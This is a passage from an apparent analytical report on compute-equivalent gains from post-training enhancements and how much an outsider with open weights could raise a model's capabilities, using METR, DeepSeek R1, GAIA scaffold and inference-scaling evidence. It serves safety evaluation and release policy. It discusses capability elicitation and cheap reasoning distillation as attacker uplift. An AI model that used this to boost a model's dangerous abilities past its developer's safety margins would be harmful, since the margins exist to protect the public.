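Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a rough idea of the size of this error in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They calculated how much compute developers save by increasing model size and training text at the same rate, instead of following an older rule that put more of the compute into model size. The saving was about 3.7-fold at the compute level they assumed for 2023, and below tenfold across much of the range in use. If PaLM 540B used 3.7 times as much compute as necessary, the chain-of-thought figure of 9 would fall to about 2.4, close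 to the appendix's range of 1.2 to 2.

Comparing models from different families can raise or lower the CEG. Two of the 13 estimates, for Toolformer and Orca, compare an enhanced model with a larger one that has a different architecture or different training data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets differed in training efficiency by no more than a factor of three. A difference in data alone could therefore account for a factor of up to three in a CEG.

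Selective reporting pushes the figures upward. Researchers who invent an enhancement choose which benchmarks to publish, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that they are more likely to include a larger model without the enhancement when the comparison makes their method look good. Nobody can calculate a CEG without that comparison, so enhancements that compared badly tend to be missing from the evidence.

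Keeping the highest CEG from each benchmark adds to the upward bias when scores are noisy. If a small model could have beaten any of several larger ones by luck, the highest figure is the most likely to be inflated by chance.

The opposite error occurs when newer plain models improve for reasons other than compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's later models also benefited from better pre-training methods. Fitting a curve to their scores attributes the whole improvement to compute, so the curve rises too steeply and understates the gain from reasoning training. The slope between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Davidson and colleagues used to estimate the LATS agent's gain of 400 may be too steep for the same reason, which would make 400 an underestimate.

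The CEG also depends on model size. Chain of thought usually helped larger PaLM models more, and small versions of Toolformer had difficulty learning to use tools. For enhancements like these, a figure from a small model understates what a large one would gain. It can overstate the gain when an enhancement corrects mistakes that larger models no longer make. Davidson and colleagues estimated each CEG at the scale used in the original paper and chose not to extrapolate to larger models. Those scales differ, so part of the variation between enhancements may come from model size.

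Compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated for agent tasks that a bare model can't attempt, because the model scores zero at every size. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another instead, but they found little data for this. The survey leaves out enhancements that make entirely new tasks possible, which biases its estimates downward, and adjusting the other figures can't correct the bias.

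### What averaging can repair

Davidson and colleagues argue that many uncertain estimates can still be informative in aggregate, rather than defending each figure separately. In their view, the estimates together show that enhancements cheaply provide improvements that would otherwise take 10 to 100 times as much pre-training. They add that experiments could identify the most misleading cases, such as tests where scaling doesn't help, so that researchers could correct or exclude them.

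Averaging reduces random error but not an error that all the estimates share. If 13 independent estimates are each off by a factor of about 3, some too high and some too low, their geometric mean is off by a factor of about 3^(1/√13), or 1.4. If a shared flaw also makes every estimate three times too high, the mean will be three times too high as well, even with 1,300 estimates.

Eight of the study's 14 rows with a CEG share a flaw because they rely on comparisons with the largest GPT-3 or PaLM model, both of which had too little training text. Dividing by the same factor of 3.7 would reduce the verifier's 26 to 7, Toolformer's 20 to 5.4 and WebGPT's 13 to 3.5. The broad finding that enhancements are often worth several times the training compute would still hold after this correction, but the finding that most of them exceed fivefold is less secure.

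Estimates of algorithmic progress in pre-training have a similar problem, which *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) examines. Researchers divide the yearly improvement in models by the benefit of a larger dataset, so the slope is again in the denominator. Firms with the largest datasets also tend to have the best algorithms, which can distort the estimated slope. A first-pass correction implies that the usual estimates overstate algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine. Adding more models of the same kind to the data would not remove the distortion.

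Direct comparisons between models also produce a wide spread. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares earlier models with later ones that matched their capability using less training compute, and reports yearly compute reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold. The median is about 10-fold, but the paper describes the method as quite unreliable because there was so little data.

### Whether a multiplier carries over to a larger model

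A developer who wants to apply a published CEG to a new open-weight model needs to know whether it holds at a much larger scale. Controlled experiments on pre-training algorithms, which change how a model is first built and trained, offer some indirect evidence. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports one such set of experiments on scaled-down versions of GPT-2. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, summarises the work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter.

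The team trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters on the same collection of web text, for 50,000 steps each. They recorded the unmodified model's prediction error at the end, then counted the steps a modified model needed to reach the same error. A modified model that needed 25,000 steps had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 2.

| Change to the model | CEG at about 50 million parameters | CEG at about 110 million parameters |
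|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps internal signals at a steady scale) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings (encode the order of tokens) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (uses a chip's memory more efficiently) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Those three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shares part of the computation that relates tokens) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (relates each token to only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

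Sanderson and colleagues call the first three changes compute-independent, because they help at small scale, and the two attention changes compute-dependent, because their benefits emerge as models grow. Their own measurements only partly support the second label. Multi-query and sparse attention were harmful in the smaller model and roughly neutral in the larger one, so neither produced a gain at either size. The evidence for large gains at scale comes from other researchers' published results, which the team used to estimate CEGs of 20 to 50 for the Transformer architecture and 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention.

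The combined CEG of the compute-independent changes wasn't constant either. It fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Josephson gives the combined figure as about 3.5 for a 165-million-parameter model, but in the full paper that result is for the 50-million-parameter model.

The larger model's figures are also inconsistent. With sparse attention, the model reached a prediction error of 3.418, lower than the plain model's 3.542. By the team's definition, a model that beats the plain model's error within the same number of steps should have a CEG of at least 1, but the paper lists 0.96.

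The training runs were short compared with the about 600,000 steps a full-size version of the model needs to finish learning. The team measured prediction error rather than scores on downstream tasks and tested no fine-tuning, prompting or other post-training enhancements.

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested the effect of scale more thoroughly by treating the CEG as a function of compute instead of a single number. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, at sizes up to about 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target for prediction error and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They estimated a 77-fold advantage by extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017. But a set of later refinements to the Transformer gave nearly the same gain at every scale they tested, and most individual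 refinements gave less than a twofold gain.

They also showed that the choice of baseline model can determine whether a gain appears to grow. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs as training budgets rise, but stays at about 2 relative to ordinary Transformers. They did not study agent scaffolding, but thought its benefits might also depend on scale.

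The 2023 evidence on whether post-training enhancements help larger models more is mixed. Chain of thought usually gave larger gains in the larger PaLM models, but in the Anthropic data, AQuA was the only test on which its benefit noticeably increased between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. A developer releasing a model larger than those in the original experiments can't tell whether a published CEG is too high or too low for it.

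## How much a single model has gained in controlled tests

Most of the 2023 estimates compare models of different sizes, and some compare models with different training data. An experimenter can avoid those differences by taking one pre-trained model, changing only the training or software added afterwards, and testing every version on the same tasks. This measures more cleanly how many points an enhancement adds, but converting those points into training compute still requires a scaling curve, whose slope is uncertain.

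### Post-training and scaffolding on GPT-4

In March 2024 METR, formerly called ARC Evals, ran an experiment of this kind on GPT-4. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its example evaluation protocol already recommended a safety margin for later enhancements, and it wanted a rough idea of how much modest extra effort could add to a model's abilities.

METR tested three versions of GPT-4: the raw pre-trained model, the first public release and an update from June 2023. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably came from a different pre-trained model. METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The first let the model run Bash commands and Python code. The second used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls, and the third added tools for browsing, editing files, interpreting images and organising the model's reasoning. In the fourth, the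 model proposed eight actions at each step, and the scaffold carried out the one that a reward model rated highest. METR had fine-tuned the reward model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

The agents attempted 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering questions that required web research. Question answering, estimation and similar puzzles made up about 60 per cent of the weighted score. METR had not used any of the tasks in its development work and believed they were absent from GPT-4's pre-training data. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task. METR intended this limit to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs, and success rates had stopped rising by that point.

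| Agent | Success rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Raw pre-trained GPT-4, simplest scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 GPT-4, simplest scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 GPT-4, all tools and reward model | 38% ± 6 |

METR calculated, presumably from unrounded scores, that OpenAI's post-training added 26 points, about as much as METR's best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR's own work added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, so a poor scaffold can hide some of a model's ability.

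METR did not express these gains as training compute. A back-of-envelope conversion is possible if GPT-4 used ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, the common estimate, and if that tenfold increase accounts for the whole 26-point difference between them. The slope is then 26 points per tenfold increase in compute:

OpenAI's post-training: 10^(26/26) = 10

METR's additions: 10^(8/26) ≈ 2

Neither multiplier is precise. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, and GPT-4 probably also benefited from better methods. If the errors in the 30 and 38 per cent scores are independent, sampling error alone means the gain could be anywhere from about 0 to 16 points, which puts the second multiplier between 1 and about 4.

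METR gave two reasons its measured gains might be too large. It picked tasks it expected to be suitably difficult for these agents, and it kept some task families only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeed on part of them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. A better prompt would probably have raised the 5 per cent score and shrunk the gain from OpenAI's post-training.

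METR had other reasons to think the estimates were too small. The tasks didn't focus on dangerous abilities, which OpenAI may have done less to improve and where easy gains may remain. METR also skipped some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. Most of its effort went into the GPT-4 agents, so more work on GPT-3.5 might have narrowed the difference between the two models. If that difference were 20 points instead of 26, the same 8-point gain would be equivalent to 2.5 times the compute.

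METR could also train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which offered supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). METR thought full access to the weights might produce substantially stronger results. People who download an open-weight model have that access, so this limitation matters most for an open release.

### Changing only the scaffold

METR tuned its scaffolds mainly for one model. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested whether the same scaffolds help different models equally. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants, and answering them requires web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting data, then ran three scaffolds on five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

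The baseline, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop. The second scaffold divides the work among a planner, an actor that carries out the steps and a rater that checks progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Each model attempted 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones three times with each scaffold. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. Starace kept extended reasoning off throughout.

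The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. It leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault in Anthropic's interface.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the Claude models this held for the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus, the most capable of the three, had the widest gap between scaffolds. It answered 56 per cent correctly with ReAct and 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater. The choice of scaffold made little difference to GPT-5.5's results.

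The largest gap, for Opus on the harder questions, falls from 28 points to 14 if the faulty runs count as wrong answers, and the gap for Sonnet falls from 22 to 10. The fault mostly affected the two planning scaffolds, so counting those runs as failures understates the benefit. A developer using these figures to set a margin should treat the Opus gap as a range of 14 to 28 points.

Starace also left ReAct with its standard tools, which included a full web browser instead of the search tool the other two scaffolds had, but no text editor. Comparisons with ReAct therefore combine the effects of the tools and the agent's structure. This weakens the experiment more as a test of structure than as evidence for a margin, because anyone with the weights can change both.

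A scaffold that helps one model can harm another. Haiku answered only 22.6 per cent of the easier questions correctly when it had to write a full plan first, its lowest score on those questions. The planning scaffolds' higher scores generally did not come from writing more. On the harder questions, ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls and 4,800 output tokens per attempt, while agents that planned first averaged 6.4 calls and 2,900 tokens. After a tool error, the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater reached a correct answer in 57 per cent of attempts, compared with 38 per cent for ReAct.

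Starace did not estimate a scaling curve for GAIA, so the gaps cannot be converted directly into compute. If the slope from METR's experiment applied, a 28-point gap would be equivalent to about 12 times the training compute and a 6-point gap to 1.7 times. But GAIA questions made up only 20 per cent of the weight in METR's task set, and the newer models may improve with compute at a different rate.

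All three scaffolds were available when Starace ran the tests, so these are elicitation gaps, which a developer can close before release by trying another scaffold. Starace cites a similar gap that Pimpale and colleagues reported in 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 per cent with little elicitation effort and 62.2 per cent with a great deal.

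### Reasoning training on a shared base model

Since the 2023 survey, reasoning training has become the largest post-training enhancement. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, provided the most detailed public example by training its chat model, V3, and its reasoning model, R1, from the same pre-trained model, V3-Base.

Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it examples to copy. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a checkable answer, such as a maths question or a programming task with tests. The training software scores each solution, compares it with the average for that problem, and adjusts the weights to make the better solutions more likely. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) counted about 8,000 such adjustments from DeepSeek's charts. During training, the model came to write words such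 as "wait" and "verify" five to seven times as often as at the start, and its accuracy on the hardest problems in the MATH set rose from about 55 to 90 per cent.

DeepSeek first made a trial model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base. It then returned to V3-Base, fine-tuned it on a set of worked examples that included cleaned-up R1-Zero answers, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning to produce R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the result with V3:

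| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school maths competition) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| GPQA diamond (PhD-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1 | 83.3 |

R1 gained most on maths and programming problems with checkable answers and much less on software repairs. DeepSeek attributed the weaker repair results to a shortage of training data for such tasks.

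DeepSeek reported using 147,000 Nvidia H800 chip-hours to train R1, which is $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, the worked examples 5,000 and the final model 41,000. Epoch AI put the pre-training of V3 at about 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million, so the reasoning training cost about 5.5 per cent as much. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives a base-model cost of about $6 million, which lowers the figure to about 5 per cent.

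Before DeepSeek released its figure of $294,000, Epoch AI had estimated that the reinforcement learning cost about $1 million. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* later described this as about 20 per cent of V3's pre-training cost. The estimate assumed 1,024 problems per step with 64 solutions each, which Epoch AI called the largest source of uncertainty. DeepSeek's figure excludes its preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

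Both shares exceed the 1 per cent limit in Anthropic's 2023 policy. A developer that had released V3-Base after considering only post-training that used less compute than that limit would not have accounted for R1.

Copying the ability into other models took far less compute. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning samples. Epoch AI estimated that a set of this size would contain about 6.4 billion tokens. Two passes through it would be about 0.09 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's pre-training. DeepSeek did not need cooperation from Alibaba, which makes Qwen, or Meta, which makes Llama, because both had already published the weights. Once one developer has trained a reasoning model and shared its outputs, a fine-tuning limit of 1 per cent no longer excludes reasoning training.

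### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, Epoch AI, 2025) gives a central estimate of about 10 for the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training in OpenAI and Anthropic models. That training probably added less than 20 per cent to the compute used to train each model. There is no reliable estimate for R1, because DeepSeek has released too few comparable models to fit a scaling curve. V3 is also an awkward baseline because it had already learned partly from the outputs of an earlier reasoning model.

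*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, disputes converting post-training gains into equivalent compute. It counts reinforcement learning among the changes that can't really be quantified as efficiency gains. The objection is strongest for tasks that no plain model could learn at any realistic scale.

Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effect of the training from that of the longer answers. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before it answers. They compared the two modes and found that the training and the extended thinking contributed about equally. A tenfold gain would then be the product of a gain of about 3.2 times from each.

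This comparison doesn't hold answer length fixed. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some of the gain credited to training may have come from the extra length. Toby Ord corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), using the same data. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it used, then measured how far the older model fell below that line at the same token count. He counted this distance as the benefit of training and the rest of the improvement as the benefit of longer reasoning.

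| Test | Points from training at equal length | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens. Ord's straight line can't hold near 0 or 100 per cent, but he reports that the training share was still smaller with every S-curve he fitted. His analysis covers one pair of models from one company and relies on the same guess about which model Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from.

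Ord argues that the training teaches a model to make good use of extra length, so his split doesn't mean that an outsider could get most of the gain by letting a model without that training write for longer. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning works largely by making longer outputs productive, but adds that it enables some tasks the model could not previously do with any amount of inference compute. On those tasks, the points from longer reasoning depend on the training too.

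Another difficulty is that a newer model may use more tokens because it is attempting larger jobs, which have more steps. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises this problem and proposes comparing the cost of the AI's work with the cost of a human doing the same task. It attributes a gain to inference scaling only if the AI's cost rises as a fraction of the human's.

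### Trading training compute for inference compute

An attacker who can't afford a larger training run may still be able to pay for many attempts or very long reasoning on one task. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) examined several techniques for trading between training and inference compute. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, they found that using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could cut training compute by about a factor of 10 at similar performance.

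In a worked example on GPQA diamond from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a model trained with 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 inference tokens to reach the reference score of 70 per cent, while one trained with 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. MIRI describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but its token counts give a ratio of about 14.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* states the exchange rate the other way round. Ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. In a later essay, Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale* (2025), uses a middle rate, at which 1,000 times the inference compute is equivalent to 100 times the training compute. If g is an enhancement's gain at equal length, and the enhanced model uses n times as many tokens per task as the plain one, the exchange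 can be written as

CEG = g × n^r

where r is the exchange rate. It is 0.5 to 1 in Forethought's range and 2/3 in Ord's version. The table gives n^r, the part of the multiplier that comes from extra inference alone.

| Increase in tokens per task | r = 0.5 | r = 2/3 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 30 times | 5.5 | 9.7 | 30 |
| 100 times | 10 | 22 | 100 |

At Ord's rate, the extra inference alone is equivalent to about 5 times the training compute if the user spends 10 times as many tokens on each task, and about 22 times if the user spends 100 times as many. If a larger plain model gets the same number of tokens and can use them equally well, the only remaining gain is g. The 30-fold increase that Ord measured on MATH level 5 is equivalent to about 10 times the training compute at his rate, close to Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning training. This agreement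 only weakly supports either figure, because Ord based his rate partly on earlier Epoch AI work.

According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, training compute and inference compute can be usefully traded for each other over a few orders of magnitude, beyond which adding more of one kind brings diminishing returns. Reasoning training can extend that range. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training let it make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long as its predecessor's. A plateau that testers find before release may therefore disappear after someone trains the model further.

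Experiments that vary both training and inference compute confirm that the multiplier needs a stated compute budget. In *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026), a team from Huawei and the University of Waterloo combined saved copies of partly trained models with extra inference compute. Some combinations matched or beat the fully trained model with up to 92 per cent less training compute, so extra inference made up for at most a 12.5-fold shortfall in training.

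*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) treats training and repeated sampling as one budget and calculates how a developer should divide it. If users will generate many answers to each question, the best choice is a smaller model trained on far more text than the usual rule recommends. The compute-optimal plain model used to calculate a CEG therefore depends on the number of answers per question.

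A tester also has to choose a method for using the compute budget. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared well-known methods under identical conditions and found that none worked best across all models and levels of difficulty. For a given type of model, however, the best result from any method kept improving as the compute budget grew. A tester who tries only one method at one budget may therefore underestimate a model, because another method or a larger budget could give a better result.

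MIT researchers also found, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by about 5 to 10 times a year for leading models. Epoch AI cites a similar rate to question how long the inference costs Ord describes will remain a burden. Much of that saving comes from newer, smaller models that match older ones. Someone who keeps using the same downloaded weights benefits only from cheaper chips and more efficient software for running them, so the full rate overstates how quickly an attacker's costs for that model would fall.

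### Whether gains shrink after good post-training

In METR's tests, OpenAI's post-training raised the raw GPT-4 model's score from 5 to 30 per cent, and METR's own additions then brought a much smaller gain. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once a competent developer has fine-tuned the model for agent work, although it still expected substantial room for improvement.

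The results of reasoning training contradict the broad version of that conclusion. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 had already had extensive post-training, and reasoning training still added large gains on maths, science and programming tests. These results are consistent with the narrower finding that METR's own techniques added little to GPT-4. METR had tried prompts, tools, supervised fine-tuning and a reward model, but its access did not allow it to train GPT-4 with reinforcement learning.

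A model with good post-training can still gain a lot, even from existing techniques. Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 two years after METR's experiment, but its score on the harder GAIA questions still varied by 14 to 28 points depending on the scaffold. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points. A developer has to measure the remaining gain on its own model, because neither the model's capability nor the care taken in training it predicts the result.

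Further reasoning training may bring smaller returns. In Ord's reading of charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on a maths competition from about 20 to 80 per cent. The same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raises the score about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

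Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started at around 1 per cent of pre-training compute. Once the two are equal, a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI doubts the exact rate because OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axes. It also cites a much smaller-scale experiment in which a better algorithm more than doubled the improvement per unit of reinforcement learning.

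If Ord is roughly right, the allowance for further reasoning training should depend on how much the developer has already done. V3-Base could gain a great deal from reasoning training that cost about 5 per cent as much as its pre-training. If a model has already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, an outsider would need a budget near the developer's own to repeat that kind of improvement. Developers can test for the cheaper gains by fine-tuning the model adversarially before release.

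Neither that test nor diminishing returns to reasoning training limits what a new kind of training could add. If Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning training is right, an allowance set in March 2024 from METR's twofold figure alone would have been about five times too small before the end of that year.

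## Adding enhancements together and projecting them forward in time

People who download a model can apply several enhancements at once and add new ones as researchers publish them. To set a single margin that covers both, a developer needs a rule for combining separate compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) and an estimate of how fast the combined gain grows.

### Why the product is too high and the largest gain too low

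The simplest rule is to multiply the gains. Under the straight-line formula, multiplying CEGs is the same as adding points:

10^(Δ₁/b) × 10^(Δ₂/b) = 10^((Δ₁ + Δ₂)/b)

Multiplying the compute-equivalent gains of two enhancements gives the right combined gain only if the second enhancement adds as many points to an already enhanced model as it would to a plain one. Composability is the share of an enhancement's gain that remains when another is already in place.

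Suppose a plain model scores 40 per cent on a test where each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points. Two enhancements each add 20 points on their own, so each has a CEG of 10. If they correct entirely different mistakes, the model reaches 80 per cent and the combined CEG is 100, the product of the two. If they correct the same mistakes, the score stays at 60 per cent and the combined CEG is 10. If each corrects a random third of the remaining mistakes, the first adds 20 points and the second about 13, so the score reaches 73 per cent and the combined CEG is about 46.

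Many published enhancements overlap in this way. WebGPT, memory retrieval and Toolformer all let a model look things up, so the second and third add less than the first. Inference compute also limits stacking. Having a verifier rate 100 attempts is practical when each attempt is a single answer. If each attempt is a run of the LATS agent, which uses 80 times the compute of a plain answer, the total is at least 8,000 times the compute of a plain answer.

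Davidson and colleagues compiled AlphaCode results in which one team added six techniques in sequence to a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The model initially solved 6.7 per cent of programming problems, then 6.6, 7.7, 6.8, 10.6, 12.4 and 12.2 per cent after each successive addition. Three additions lowered the score, although drops that small may be noise. The fourth and fifth raised it by a combined 5.6 points, about the same as the net gain from all six.

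Davidson and colleagues suspected such diminishing returns and also wanted to know whether the total improvement from combining enhancements has a ceiling. They couldn't settle either point from their survey, because few papers reported results for enhancements both separately and together.

Counting only the largest gain can underestimate the combined effect, because some enhancements complement each other. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (2024) tested automatic prompt improvement and fine-tuning on nine pairs of task and model. In seven of the nine, using both gave the best result, so a margin that allowed only for the better method would have been too small. The paper's strategies raised scores by 2.5 to 10 per cent on GSM8K and by 5 to 78 per cent on HotPotQA.

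### A formula for the combined gain

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos proposed a rule between these two extremes in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They wrote the paper for SaferAI, which works on quantitative risk assessments of frontier models, with open release and stolen weights in mind. They published it as background for planned experiments and warned that it contained a lot of guesswork.

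Davidson and colleagues counted an enhancement only if it used at most 10 per cent of the original training compute and multiplied inference compute by at most 100. They called both limits very arbitrary. The training limit is ten times the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy and would admit reasoning training of the kind DeepSeek used. They did not enforce the inference limit, and their table includes the verifier at 200 times the inference compute and LATS at about 160 times. The LATS researchers had confirmed a figure of about 168, roughly double the estimate of 80 that Davidson and colleagues used.

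They then converted each published gain into a gain on an "average task". They treated five kinds of test as most relevant to risk: question answering, common-sense reasoning, maths, coding and broad mixtures of tasks. They multiplied an enhancement's CEG by one-fifth if it helped with one kind and by two-fifths if it helped with two. For example, they put WebGPT's gain on question answering at 20 and multiplied it by 2/5 to get a gain of 8 on an average task.

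This arithmetic treats a CEG of 0 as no gain, but no gain is a CEG of 1. An enhancement with a CEG of 4 on coding and no effect elsewhere would get an adjusted CEG of 0.8, which is a loss. Applying the fraction to the logarithm of the CEG avoids this problem and gives WebGPT 20^(2/5), or about 3.3. The adjustments were also inconsistent, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledged. They reduced the maths verifier's gain only from 26 to 20, although the one-fifth rule would have given about 5.

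They then combined the enhancements within each category. Composability enters as an exponent on the smaller of the two numbers, where 1 means full multiplication and 0 means that the smaller gain adds nothing. Few-shot prompting had a CEG of 26 and chain of thought had 3, with a composability of 0.5:

26 × 3^0.5 ≈ 45

The exponents ranged from 0 to 0.9, and nearly all were guesses. Majority voting got 0.9 because it seemed largely independent of the other ways of choosing an answer.

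The last step combines the category totals. They sorted the totals from largest to smallest and raised each successive one to a further power of a constant M:

Total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

They set M at 0.6. The table works through the rule on their totals for October 2023.

| Category | Category total | Exponent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 169 | 1 | 169 |
| Solution choice | 161 | 0.6 | 21.1 |
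| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 0.216 | 2.3 |
| Tools | 16 | 0.13 | 1.4 |
| All five multiplied | | | about 45,500 |

The exponent depends on a category's rank, so the smallest category has little effect on the combined figure. Doubling the total for tools from 16 to 32 would raise that figure by only 9 per cent. It would therefore barely reflect the risk that worries a developer whose model is connected to laboratory equipment. The figure also depends on the number of categories, since merging two or splitting one changes the exponents of the rest.

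The choice of M matters far more. At M = 0, only the largest total counts and the result is 169. At M = 0.3 it is about 1,200, and at M = 1, which is plain multiplication, it is about 860 million. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 by weighing arguments for higher and lower values, trying a few combinations, and taking the median of what seemed roughly right.

Their main evidence for a higher value came from HotPotQA. They took the results to show a CEG of about 4 for ReAct alone, about 400 for LATS alone, and about 1,850 for the two together, slightly more than the product of the separate gains. But the figure of 400 rests on a 39-point difference that Davidson and colleagues had taken as the improvement of LATS over ReAct, not the gain from LATS without ReAct. The two teams used the same results, so at least one misread them, and the case for near-perfect composability is weak.

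The total for data, the largest category, also contains an unexplained jump. It starts at 30, for InstructGPT. The next entry, fine-tuning on self-written coding puzzles, has a composability of 0 and should leave the total at 30, but the table lists 134. A later entry, OctoPack, which fine-tunes models on code changes, raises the total from 134 to 169. Starting from 30, it would have raised the total only to 38. With that correction, the combined total at M = 0.6 falls from about 45,500 to about 19,000.

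Even the lower figure looks too high. Lifland and colleagues thought it practically impossible for enhancements to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, and they used this example to illustrate that GPT-2's CEG has a ceiling below 10,000. Their formula gives a total above that ceiling for the average task.

A real agent with several enhancements gives a much smaller number than 45,500. The best GPT-4 agent that METR (2024) built used all five categories of enhancement and scored 33 points above the raw pre-trained model. At the slope of 26 points per tenfold increase used earlier, this is equivalent to about 19 times the training compute. If the true slope were half as steep, it would be about 350 times, still less than a hundredth of 45,500. METR's raw model could already run code, and METR put only modest effort into each technique, so its agent was not the best possible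 stack. To close the gap, correcting for these two limitations would have to raise the estimate more than 100-fold.

### What experiments on combinations have found

Lifland and colleagues called for experiments that test combinations of enhancements on the same benchmarks. Several teams have since tested combinations, mostly of scaffold parts. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The components were an instruction to plan, access to tools, working memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt to reflect after each step.

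Over ten repeated runs on HotPotQA, the model scored 0.233 out of 1 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. On GSM8K maths problems, it scored 22 per cent with tools alone. Adding step-by-step reasoning and reflection raised this to 43 per cent, but then adding planning and memory lowered it to 24 per cent.

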